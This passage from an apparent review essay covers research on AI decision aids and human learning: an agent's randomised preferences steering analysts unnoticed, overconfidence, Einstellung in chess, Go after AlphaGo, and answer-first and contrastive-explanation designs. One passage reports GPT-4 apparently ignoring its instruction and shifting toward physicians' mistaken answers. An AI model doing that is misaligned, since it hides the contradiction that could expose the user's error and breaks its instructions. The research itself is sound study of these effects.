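The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the technical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance, but some would have chosen it anyway. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative, which is a better measure of the agent's influence. If nobody chose an option just because the agent favoured the other one, reversing the coin flip that decided which option the agent favoured would have reversed the choice in about 72% of decisions. Analysts who had already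 taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain, at 17 points (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory analysis suggests that the agent affected the conclusion mainly through the technical choices that led to it. An analyst who resisted the agent's final recommendation could therefore sincerely believe the conclusion was her own, even though coin flips had settled much of the analysis behind it.

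### Influence without a right answer

Both options in each decision were defensible, so an analyst who adopted the agent's choice had not chosen wrongly, and the term over-reliance does not apply. The trial can still show that the agent influenced the analysts, because the coin flips made its preferences independent of their own views and of the merits of the options.

Following the agent may even have been a good policy overall. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

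The analysts' written answers afterwards indicate that they hadn't noticed the agent's influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

These answers do not prove that the analysts had forgotten where their arguments came from, because people asked to justify a statistical method normally give reasons for it rather than name whoever suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent had persuaded the analysts or they had merely gone along with it.

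An analyst who found the agent's argument convincing may have learned something from it. But if the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have found the opposite argument just as convincing, so she may know one side's case without knowing when each option is better. To test whether she knows that, researchers would have to give her a new dataset without the agent and ask her to make the strongest case for each option before choosing.

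The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar, older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally. When asked directly, the students admitted the influence, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

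The Anthropic trial had only 50 participants, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 of them had begun. The effect on the technical decisions is too large for either fact to cast much doubt on it. The small sample matters more for another finding, reported by 凤凰网, that neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, because a moderate protective effect of expertise would be easy to miss with 50 people.

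### Mistaking the internet for one's own knowledge

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published better evidence that people confuse outside information with their own knowledge in 2015, from nine experiments on internet search. In the basic design, some participants searched online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics, such as the weather or American history.

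People who had searched rated their knowledge of unrelated topics more highly, though nothing they had just read could have improved their answers. The effect remained when both groups spent the same time on the same material, and appeared even when the search found no answer. Further experiments tested whether people had thought they were being asked what they could look up, or had become more confident about everything, and found that neither explained the results.

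In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. Participants who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things more highly than participants who read the same explanations without searching. Something about searching, and not only the information, therefore seems to raise people's opinion of their knowledge.

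A common explanation is transactive memory, in which couples or colleagues each remember different things and rely on one another for the rest. People who treat the internet as such a partner may count its knowledge as theirs. In a well-known 2011 paper, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that hard questions made people think of computers, but a large replication project led by Colin Camerer failed to reproduce that result in 2018. This weakens one argument for the explanation but does not contradict the experiments by Fisher and colleagues, which measured something else.

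Marcoccia and colleagues argue that AI may inflate people's confidence more than search does, because a search can turn up sources that disagree while a chatbot usually gives a single decisive answer. Their experiments had no search group, so they could not test this. Eliseev and Marsh's results give a reason to expect the opposite, because if the act of searching inflates confidence, a machine that displays its diagnosis unasked might inflate it less.

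### How people rate themselves after using AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied whether people who use AI can judge their own performance. In their first experiment, 246 people solved 20 logical problems from the US law school admission test with an AI's help. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI in earlier research, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. A second experiment with 452 people replicated the results. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the overestimates.

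People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a better technical understanding of AI may not be enough to keep people realistic about how well they perform.

The four-point overestimate doesn't measure how much credit people took for the AI's work. Moore and Healy found that some overestimation is normal on difficult tasks even without AI. Participants also estimated the score they had achieved with the AI, not what they could have achieved alone. Suppose someone would get 10 problems right alone, gets 13 right with the AI and thinks she got 17. She may believe that she has become a better reasoner, or she may believe that the AI is nearly always right and still know that she would get 10 alone.

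To measure what people think they know on their own, researchers have to ask them about a test taken without the machine. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closer to this. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, apparently taken without AI. One group had practised without AI and another with ordinary access to it. The other three groups had practised with AI and also received feedback on their thinking, rewards for effort, or both.

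All five groups underestimated their scores. People who had practised without AI scored 0.93 questions more than they predicted, and those with ordinary AI access scored 0.53 more. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.219). The groups also did not differ detectably in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

That overall test can miss a difference between two groups. The published means and spreads imply that people with ordinary AI access rated themselves 0.40 questions higher, relative to their scores, than people without AI (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.78, not corrected for other possible comparisons). This is at most a hint that AI use raises people's opinion of themselves. If it did so in this experiment, it also made them more realistic, because everyone had started from too low an estimate.

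### From overrated knowledge to missed learning

Fernandes connects these results to learning. In a statement published by the research institute HIIT, she says that current AI tools do not help people become aware of their own thinking and that "we are not learning about our mistakes". The connection is plausible, but her experiments, like those on film questions and internet search, measured how people judged their performance, not what they learned afterwards.

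The argument that machine help blocks learning in this way has three steps. People use the machine's answers, come to overrate what they could do alone, and therefore put too little effort into learning. The first step is well supported. The search experiments are good evidence for the second, but the evidence from studies of AI is weaker, and the third step is an inference.

Overconfidence may not hinder learning. A trainee who thinks she is good at reading scans might enjoy the work and practise more. Even if people who overrate themselves after using AI do learn less, the cause may be that they copy its answers and so get less practice.

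A suitable experiment would change people's opinion of their own ability while keeping their practice the same. Every participant would classify a scan, see the program's answer and then give a final classification. After 100 scans, the researchers would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants how many of their first answers were right, and the other half how many of their final answers were right. The trainee who gets 60% right alone and 90% with the program would be told either 60 or 90, and both numbers would be true.

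Participants would then predict how many new scans they could classify correctly alone. They could study explanations of their earlier mistakes for as long as they liked, and a week later they would take an unaided test on new scans. If overrating oneself prevents learning, those who saw their final scores should make higher predictions, study for less time and do worse on the test. If they make higher predictions but do just as well, overrating oneself does not harm learning, at least over a week. A third group would see no score, so that researchers could tell whether a high score discourages study or a low one encourages it.

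This design would probably understate the problem in ordinary use. Participants who write down a first answer can see how often they change it, which makes it harder to take credit for the program's work. Many users never settle on an answer before they see the program's, so they have no record of what they would have said without it.

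## Inertia: keeping an old method after a better one has been shown

Inertia is the third obstacle that Abdel-Karim and colleagues name. A trainee can form her own answer, judge her ability fairly and admit that the machine detected a mistake, yet still read the next scan the way she read the last one. Researchers use the word "inertia" for several different things, not all of which affect what a person learns from being contradicted.

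### Three meanings of the word

In 2002, the management researcher Shu-hsien Liao described how people approach new problems with the knowledge and routines they already have. For example, a doctor who learned to judge lung nodules by their size may keep measuring size even when the shape of the edge would be more informative.

Polites and Karahanna (2012), in *Shackled to the Status Quo*, studied people who stay with a familiar computer system. They define inertia as attachment to existing behaviour even if there are better alternatives or incentives to change. People may keep using a system without thinking about it, because change would be stressful, or despite knowing that it is not the best. Habit, an automatic response to a cue, can lead to inertia but differs from it, because someone with a strong habit may still be willing to change.

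In one survey, 334 students who shared files for group projects by e-mail read about Google Docs as an alternative. Students showed more inertia if e-mail was a stronger habit, if they felt they had invested more in it, or if they expected switching to take more effort. Those with more inertia thought less of Google Docs and were less inclined to use it. In the statistical model, the total effect of inertia on their intention to use Google Docs was −0.38, about as strong as the effect of finding it easy to use or better than e-mail (0.40 each). But the students answered the questions about inertia and Google Docs in the same questionnaire, so a low opinion of Google Docs may have made them more attached to e-mail.

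The third meaning is conservatism, the psychologist Ward Edwards's term for revising beliefs too little. In his best-known example, from the 1960s, one bag contains 70% red and 30% blue chips, and another contains the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. The probability that this is the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically say between 70% and 80%. Someone who answers 75% gives the evidence about a third of its proper weight, close to the weight radiologists gave an AI's evidence in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

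A doctor who never opens a new program gets no contradictions from it, so staying with a familiar system does not directly affect learning from a contradiction. But people can knowingly keep an inferior way of reading scans, just as they can knowingly keep an inferior program. Conservatism and reliance on old routines both affect learning directly. A conservative doctor, like the physician with a learning rate of 0.02, learns slowly but will reach the right belief with enough cases. A doctor whose routine leaves out the edge of a nodule may not improve however many cases she sees.

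### Luchins's water jars

The classic demonstration of the second problem is an experiment that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give two of his puzzles. In the first, people have jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water and must measure out exactly 100. If A, B and C are the three jars in order, the solution is

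B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100

After several puzzles with the same solution, people get jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and must measure out 20. The familiar rule works again, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20. But there is a shorter way:

A − C = 23 − 3 = 20

*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of participants who had practised a long rule for solving Luchins's jar puzzles missed a shorter method. Luchins then gave them a puzzle that only the short method could solve, such as measuring out 25 units with jars holding 28, 76 and 3 units, where the long rule gives 42. This time 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long rule. Psychologists call this persistence with a practised method the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

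The last puzzle is closest to an error revealed by a machine. Anyone who tried the old rule could see from the arithmetic that it gave the wrong amount, so people failed because they could not find another method, not because they refused to admit a mistake. A decision-support system that only gives a different answer could leave a doctor in the same position. She would learn from the answer "malignant" that her reading may be wrong, but not what to look at instead.

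### Chess players who kept looking at the old solution

People who have solved only five practice puzzles are not experts, and experts might be more flexible. Bilalić and colleagues tested this by asking chess players to find the quickest win in a position. The position allowed a "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence that good players know by heart, and a less familiar win in three moves. Players who missed the short win then saw an almost identical position, with one bishop moved so that only the short win worked. Weaker players saw only this second position.

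| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win when both worked | Found the short win when only it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | More than 5 | 100% | Not needed |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

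Every expert could find the short win when the familiar win was removed. When the familiar win was available, they did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it. With a gap that large, the weaker player would almost never win a game against the stronger one. Experiments with other positions gave similar results.

Lack of effort does not explain the failures. All the players looked for a shorter solution after spotting the smothered mate, and those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, roughly seven to ten seconds. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions underestimated the effect. They predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the short win, but none did.

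Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded the eye movements of a new group of Candidate Masters to find out what went wrong during the search. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) reports that these players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. The researchers argue that a familiar pattern directs attention to whatever fits it, so people notice more evidence in its favour and believe they have searched with an open mind. Normally this saves time, because a method that has worked before will usually work again.

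The old solution still interfered after it stopped working. Players who had first seen the position with both wins took an average of 78 seconds to find the short win in the second position. Similar players who started with the second position took 37 seconds, although they had less experience with the problem.

In these experiments, nobody contradicted the players while they searched, and the smothered mate did win the game. The experiments therefore explain why people overlook a better method more directly than why they keep an old one after being shown a better one. The one example of the latter came when the researchers told players that the short win had also existed in the first position. Bilalić and McLeod quote one player who refused to believe it as saying, "It is a different problem; it must be."

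### When the old method fails or a new one becomes familiar

People abandon a familiar method more easily when it is clearly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved away from it. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the players rarely looked at the better one.

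A doctor's method of diagnosis usually works well enough that she can treat each mistake as an exception. For example, she may read scans correctly 80% of the time. This kind of inertia should therefore be strongest where the old method is fairly good and the new one is only somewhat better, which is also where a competent professional can learn from a decision-support system.

Practice can replace one familiar solution with another. Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, in which ten of 12 chess players missed two short wins because they saw a smothered mate. Half of the players then practised problems with one kind of short win, and half practised the other. When shown the original position again, they used the short win they had practised but still missed the other one, because the better method they had learned now kept them from seeing the alternative.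 The players had already seen this position, so the test does not show how well they would do on new ones.

### Doubting a method and still using it

Overconfidence and inertia can produce the same behaviour for different reasons. An overconfident doctor keeps her method because she thinks it is better than it is. A doctor with inertia may know that another method is better but still use the old one, because it comes to mind first or because changing would take effort. Feedback that corrects the overconfident doctor's opinion of her method should lead her to change, but it should make little difference to a doctor who already knows the other method is better.

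The chess players belong partly to both groups, because inertia in attention can cause overconfidence. Their attention had stayed on the familiar solution, the smothered mate, which made them too sure that it was the quickest win.

An experiment with radiologists is even harder to classify. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight practising radiologists to look for significant prostate cancer in the MRI scans of 75 patients with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The radiologists gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and could then change their own. They were right in 63.2% of cases alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 69.3%. They changed only about a fifth of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted, and 44% of the ones they kept were right.

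At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help. They had to answer a question about these figures before reading 100 more cases, half of them from the first round. On the repeated cases, their accuracy with the AI was 65.7% in the first round and 64.7% in the second. This comparison may miss some effect of the summary, because the researchers also changed the second round to show the AI's diagnosis from the start.

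The radiologists' modest confidence is consistent with inertia. They averaged about 3.3 in the first round, on a scale where 3 means "moderately certain" and 5 "extremely certain", and seeing the AI's diagnosis barely changed this. Their low ratings of the AI's accuracy are consistent with overconfidence. They rated it 2.4 out of 5 after the first round and 2.1 after the second, even though they had seen that it was more accurate than they were. But a radiologist could reasonably give a low rating to a program that is wrong in three cases out of ten and still think it better than herself. The survey had no question about who was more often right when the radiologists and the AI disagreed, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

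The published counts also suggest reasons that involve neither bias. The table groups the first-round disagreements by what the radiologist had said.

| Radiologist's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Kept by the radiologist | Right when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | No cancer | 79 of 101 (78%) | 16 of 79 (20%) |
| No cancer | Cancer | 65 of 80 (81%) | 48 of 65 (74%) |

Radiologists who kept a diagnosis of "no cancer" were usually right, and some had noticed that the AI raised too many alarms. Those who kept a diagnosis of "cancer" were usually wrong, but they may have preferred an unnecessary biopsy to a missed tumour. Given these counts, keeping a "cancer" diagnosis was worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about four times as bad as raising a false alarm.

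If caution were the main reason, however, radiologists would have kept "cancer" more often than "no cancer". They kept the two about equally often, as they would if they were reluctant to change any diagnosis. Caution about cancer and distrust of the AI's alarms may also have offset each other. The experiment can show that the radiologists relied on the AI too little for the best accuracy, but not why. It also had no unaided test after the first round, so it does not show whether they learned anything from the contradictions.

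### Go professionals after AlphaGo

The best evidence that experts can overcome inertia comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Other programs stronger than any human appeared over the next year, and players began to study with them. Lee said that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

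Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, another program stronger than any human, choose its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. The score for each move is

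decision quality = 100 − (win rate after the program's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both rates in percent. If the program's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the human's 52%, the human's move scores 97.

Decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The analysis compared players with themselves over time, so a new generation replacing the old one does not alone explain the improvement. In the main statistical model, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so these gains could together add roughly 18 points to the chance of beating an opponent who had not improved.

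The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen earlier in their records, and subtracting its number from 60. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 therefore scores 50. Novelty should fall as the record of past games grows, but it jumped after the new programs appeared, as players abandoned traditional openings sooner.

These new moves also became better. Before the change, a novel move scored on average about 0.61 points less than other moves at the same stage of the game. Afterwards it scored only 0.09 less, so novel moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones. The researchers caution that they have not proved that novelty caused the improvement.

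Professionals might merely have memorised the programs' moves, which would be closer to copying than to learning. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of human moves that matched the program's choice. The remaining moves had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply, but these moves had also improved.
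- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's choice, which would have taken a player out of any memorised sequence. These replies had improved as well.

Players make these moves without a program's help, so the results are close to an unaided test on new cases, repeated over several years. Memorisation probably accounts for some of the gain. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves and found that professionals' moves improved most early in the game and became more like the AI's.

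The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group, because every professional could study with the new programs. Something else may have improved play at the same time, but after 66 years of little improvement this would be a remarkable coincidence. The data also do not show how much each player used the programs, or whether some kept their old methods throughout.

### Chess players who trained with computers

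Chess offers a comparison group that Go lacks, because chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Western players pulled ahead of Soviet players after 1977 and lost their advantage after 1989, as expected if training with the computers helped.

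Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points, which made the player about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal opponent. This probably underestimates the effect of training, because the researchers knew only whether computers were available in a player's region, not who used one. Early models always opened the same way with white, so people usually played white when they trained. Players improved more with white than with black, as expected if training caused the gain.

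Only players weaker than the computers of the time benefited from access to them, and those with few human opponents nearby benefited most. Players with access also became worse at exploiting human blunders, probably because computers rarely blundered and so gave them less practice at it than human opponents would have.

These results are stronger evidence than the Go results that machines caused players to improve, but weaker evidence about inertia. These players may have gained from having more games to practise with, without giving up any old method, whereas the Go professionals demonstrably departed from how they and their predecessors had played.

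### What games have that most work lacks

A Go player learns who won within hours and can play again the next day. After the game, a program can evaluate every move, including moves nobody played. A radiologist may wait years to learn whether a nodule was benign, and she never finds out what would have happened to the same patient under a different decision. A player risks nothing by trying an unfamiliar opening in practice, whereas a doctor who tries an unfamiliar way of reading scans may harm someone.

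Professional players also knew that the machine was better than they were, because AlphaGo had publicly beaten one of the best players in the world. When a program disagreed with a professional, the professional was almost certainly wrong, whereas the AI in the prostate experiment was right in only 60% of disagreements. Players were also under competitive pressure to change, because anyone who kept an inferior opening would lose to rivals who had dropped it.

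No study has separated these conditions, so it is unclear which matter most. The chess results suggest that the machine's strength matters, since players stronger than the computers did not improve.

### When keeping a method is reasonable

A single case in which a machine contradicts a doctor and proves right is weak evidence against her method. Suppose she thinks the machine is right in either 60% or 40% of their disagreements. She should multiply her odds that it is the better judge by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, each time it proves right, and divide them by 1.5 each time it proves wrong. The table assumes she starts with a 20% belief that the machine is the better judge.

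| Disagreements with a known outcome | Machine right | Belief that the machine is the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 10 | 6 | 36% |
| 23 | 14 | 65% |
| 50 | 30 | 94% |

The third row is close to the average radiologist's experience in the first round of the prostate experiment. It should have led a sceptic to lean towards the AI, but not to feel sure about it. If the two possibilities were 90% and 10%, as they might be with a much stronger machine, two disagreements in which the machine was right would raise the doctor's belief from 20% to 95%. Go professionals could therefore abandon old methods after far less experience than a radiologist would need.

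Even a doctor who believes that another method is better may have reason to keep her own, because relearning takes time and she will make extra mistakes while the new method is unfamiliar. Counting only correct diagnoses, trying it is worthwhile if

q · g · N > k

Here q is the probability that the new method is better, g is the number of extra correct diagnoses it would give per case if it is better, N is the number of cases she still expects to read, and k is the number of extra mistakes she would make while trying it. The formula assumes that if the new method proves no better, she will notice and return to the old one.

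Suppose the new method would give two more correct diagnoses per 100 scans, but trying it would cause ten mistakes. A doctor with 1,000 scans left before retirement should not try it after one contradiction, because q is 27% and she can expect to gain only about five correct diagnoses. After 50 contradictions with the results in the table, she can expect to gain about 19, so she should try it. A younger colleague with 5,000 scans left can expect to gain 27 even when q is 27%, so she should try the new method although she thinks it is probably no better than her own.

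## Which changes to systems and training help people learn

Few workplaces can offer the quick feedback and safe practice that Go players have. But designers can decide when a system shows its answer, how it explains it and which cases it helps with. Most experiments on these choices measured decisions made with the machine's help, so they are better evidence of whether people switch answers than of whether they learn.

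### Answering before the machine does

To address automation bias, a system can ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. This leaves a record of what the person thought, which the machine's answer can then contradict.

Committing to an answer may also make people more attached to it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people stick with decisions they have put effort into and look for evidence that confirms them. People who reverse a decision also tend to feel more regret, even when reversals improve the results.

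Suppose a trainee would misread 100 scans that a program reads correctly. If she sees the program's answers first, she might form her own view of only 40 of them and accept the correction on 80% of those, which gives her 32 mistakes to learn from. If she has to answer first, she forms a view of all 100 and has more mistakes to learn from if she accepts more than 32% of the corrections.

The most favourable evidence comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, by Yin, Ngiam and Tan, in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses without AI advice, with advice from the start, or with advice after a first diagnosis. Physicians who answered first were the most accurate and the best calibrated, and those without AI did worst. Those who answered first also examined the clinical information more thoroughly than those who had advice from the start, and were better at telling right advice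 from wrong. They gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, which suggests that committing to an answer did not stop them from using advice that contradicted it.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found much less benefit. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and in the third it contradicted the witnesses. About half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest judged it afterwards. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first agreed with the witnesses, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's wrong assessment first.

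This comparison shows how wrong advice affects judgement, but not whether answering first protects people from it, because one group had not yet seen the advice. When that group saw the advice and could confirm or change it, the share who agreed with the witnesses fell from 66% to 43%. At the same step, 34% of the other group agreed with the witnesses, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.256). In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of those who judged first were right at this step on all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 30% of the others.

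Few participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright. Of the 74 who judged first in the first experiment, ten ended with that verdict and 32 chose "medium", which also counted as wrong. Someone who reads seven statements suggesting innocence, then sees that an apparently competent system has rated guilt as likely, has some reason to be less sure. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from people sensibly revising their judgments when they did not know how reliable the system was.

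Experts may resist advice more once they have recorded their own answer. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing an AI's rarely revised them. Compared with radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, they agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it less useful. They were also less likely to want a second opinion from a colleague when they disagreed with the AI, so disagreeing with it does not seem to have made them doubt themselves. But revising meant going back to a finished form, so they may have been avoiding effort as well as defending their answers.

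The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its output from the start improved only slightly because they also accepted its errors. Answering before seeing the AI's output did not noticeably slow the work.

The difficulty of the case may determine which effect is stronger. *The Devil's Advocate*, a seminar abstract from the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Answering before they saw the system's advice helped them on cases of medium difficulty but could make them less accurate on hard ones. The abstract attributes the loss of accuracy to professional identity, because advice that contradicts an answer experts have already given can feel like a challenge to their authority. If so, answering first may work worst on the cases where experts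 have most to learn.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after assessing written cases themselves. Overall, those who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better (95% interval 1.1% to 16%). Physicians who used only conventional resources scored 75% overall.

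The researchers showed GPT-4 the physician's answer and instructed it to analyse each case before considering that answer, but the transcripts suggest that it did not. If a model's output shifts towards the user's mistake, the user no longer sees the contradiction that could have exposed the mistake. A system can avoid this by storing the user's first answer without passing it to the model.

All these results concern the case at hand. On the unaided tests in the meal and news experiments, answering first brought no clear benefit.

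### Making people wait or ask for help

Answering first is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, habitual judgement when people make a decision. Clinicians used them before AI, for example in checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with 199 online participants, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. The three designs made participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The AI was wrong about the ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

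| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The designs seem to have made people a little more reluctant to accept any suggestion, good or bad. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

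Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the designs that reduce over-reliance most are also the least popular, but the evidence for this is modest. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), though the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system often were not statistically significant. Waiting also slows work, since a 30-second delay on each of 100 scans adds 50 minutes to a doctor's day.

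The benefits may not carry over to other work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. They failed especially among people with a low "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. The 2021 experiment did not test participants unaided, so it cannot show whether the extra thought taught them anything about food.

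### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

An explanation of the machine's answer may not show a person why her own answer was wrong. A doctor who judges nodules by size may read that a program classified a nodule as malignant because of its edge, and still not see why size misled her. A contrastive explanation compares the machine's answer with the one she probably had in mind. It addresses overconfidence by giving her a reason to doubt her own answer, and inertia by showing her what to look at instead.

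*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 online participants. In each task, participants read about a fictional person and chose the best of seven types of exercise for them. One of these people, Natalie, is a retired 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggests pilates. The ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, which Natalie also wants.

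The system creates the contrast in four steps:

1. One model, based on an expert's judgements, scores each exercise for Natalie and picks the best.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicts which other exercise they would pick.
3. The system compares the two exercises feature by feature.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into a short text.

For each feature, such as flexibility, the comparison in the third step is

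difference = w · (m − h)

Here w is the feature's weight in the expert model, m is how well the machine's choice suits the person on that feature, and h is the same measure for the likely human choice. A positive difference is a reason to prefer the machine's choice.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14.

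| Help during practice | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 59% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 58% | 47% |

People who saw contrasts with the predicted answer did better on the unaided test than those who saw ordinary explanations (d = 0.35, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.60), and both groups were about equally accurate during practice. The gain was small, at eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. But this is one of the few designs that improved learning while still telling people what the machine recommended.

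The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers applied an exclusion rule only to the groups with AI, removing participants whose accuracy was below 20% or who kept choosing the same exercise. This would raise those groups' scores even if the AI's help had taught them nothing. The comparison between types of explanation does not have this problem, because the same rule applied to all the groups being compared.

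In the fourth row of the table, people answered first and then read why their own answer was worse than the AI's. Although these explanations addressed the answer each person had actually given, this group did not do significantly better on the unaided test than people given ordinary explanations (d = 0.16, 95% interval −0.08 to 0.40). They also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw the AI's answer contrasted with the one they were predicted to give. A system can therefore address a likely mistake without waiting for the user to make it, but it needs records of what people usually choose, and these may be poor for rare diseases.

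Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, the researchers had it recommend the wrong exercise people were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared it with an even worse one. A careful reader would find good reasons to prefer one wrong answer to another. Contrasts might protect people better if the alternative were sometimes the right answer, but this experiment did not test that.

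Other kinds of explanation can also make people accept wrong advice, as Khanna and colleagues found with medical students. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation that points to the edge of a nodule makes a diagnosis easier to check, but a fluent paragraph that repeats the conclusion does not.

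### Choosing help for learning instead of accuracy

The best help for making a decision may not be the best help for learning. If the aim is for the user to read the current scan correctly, a system should show a reliable answer, but if the aim is for her to read the next scan better, it might show only a relevant fact. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes software that chooses between these aims. It could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help.

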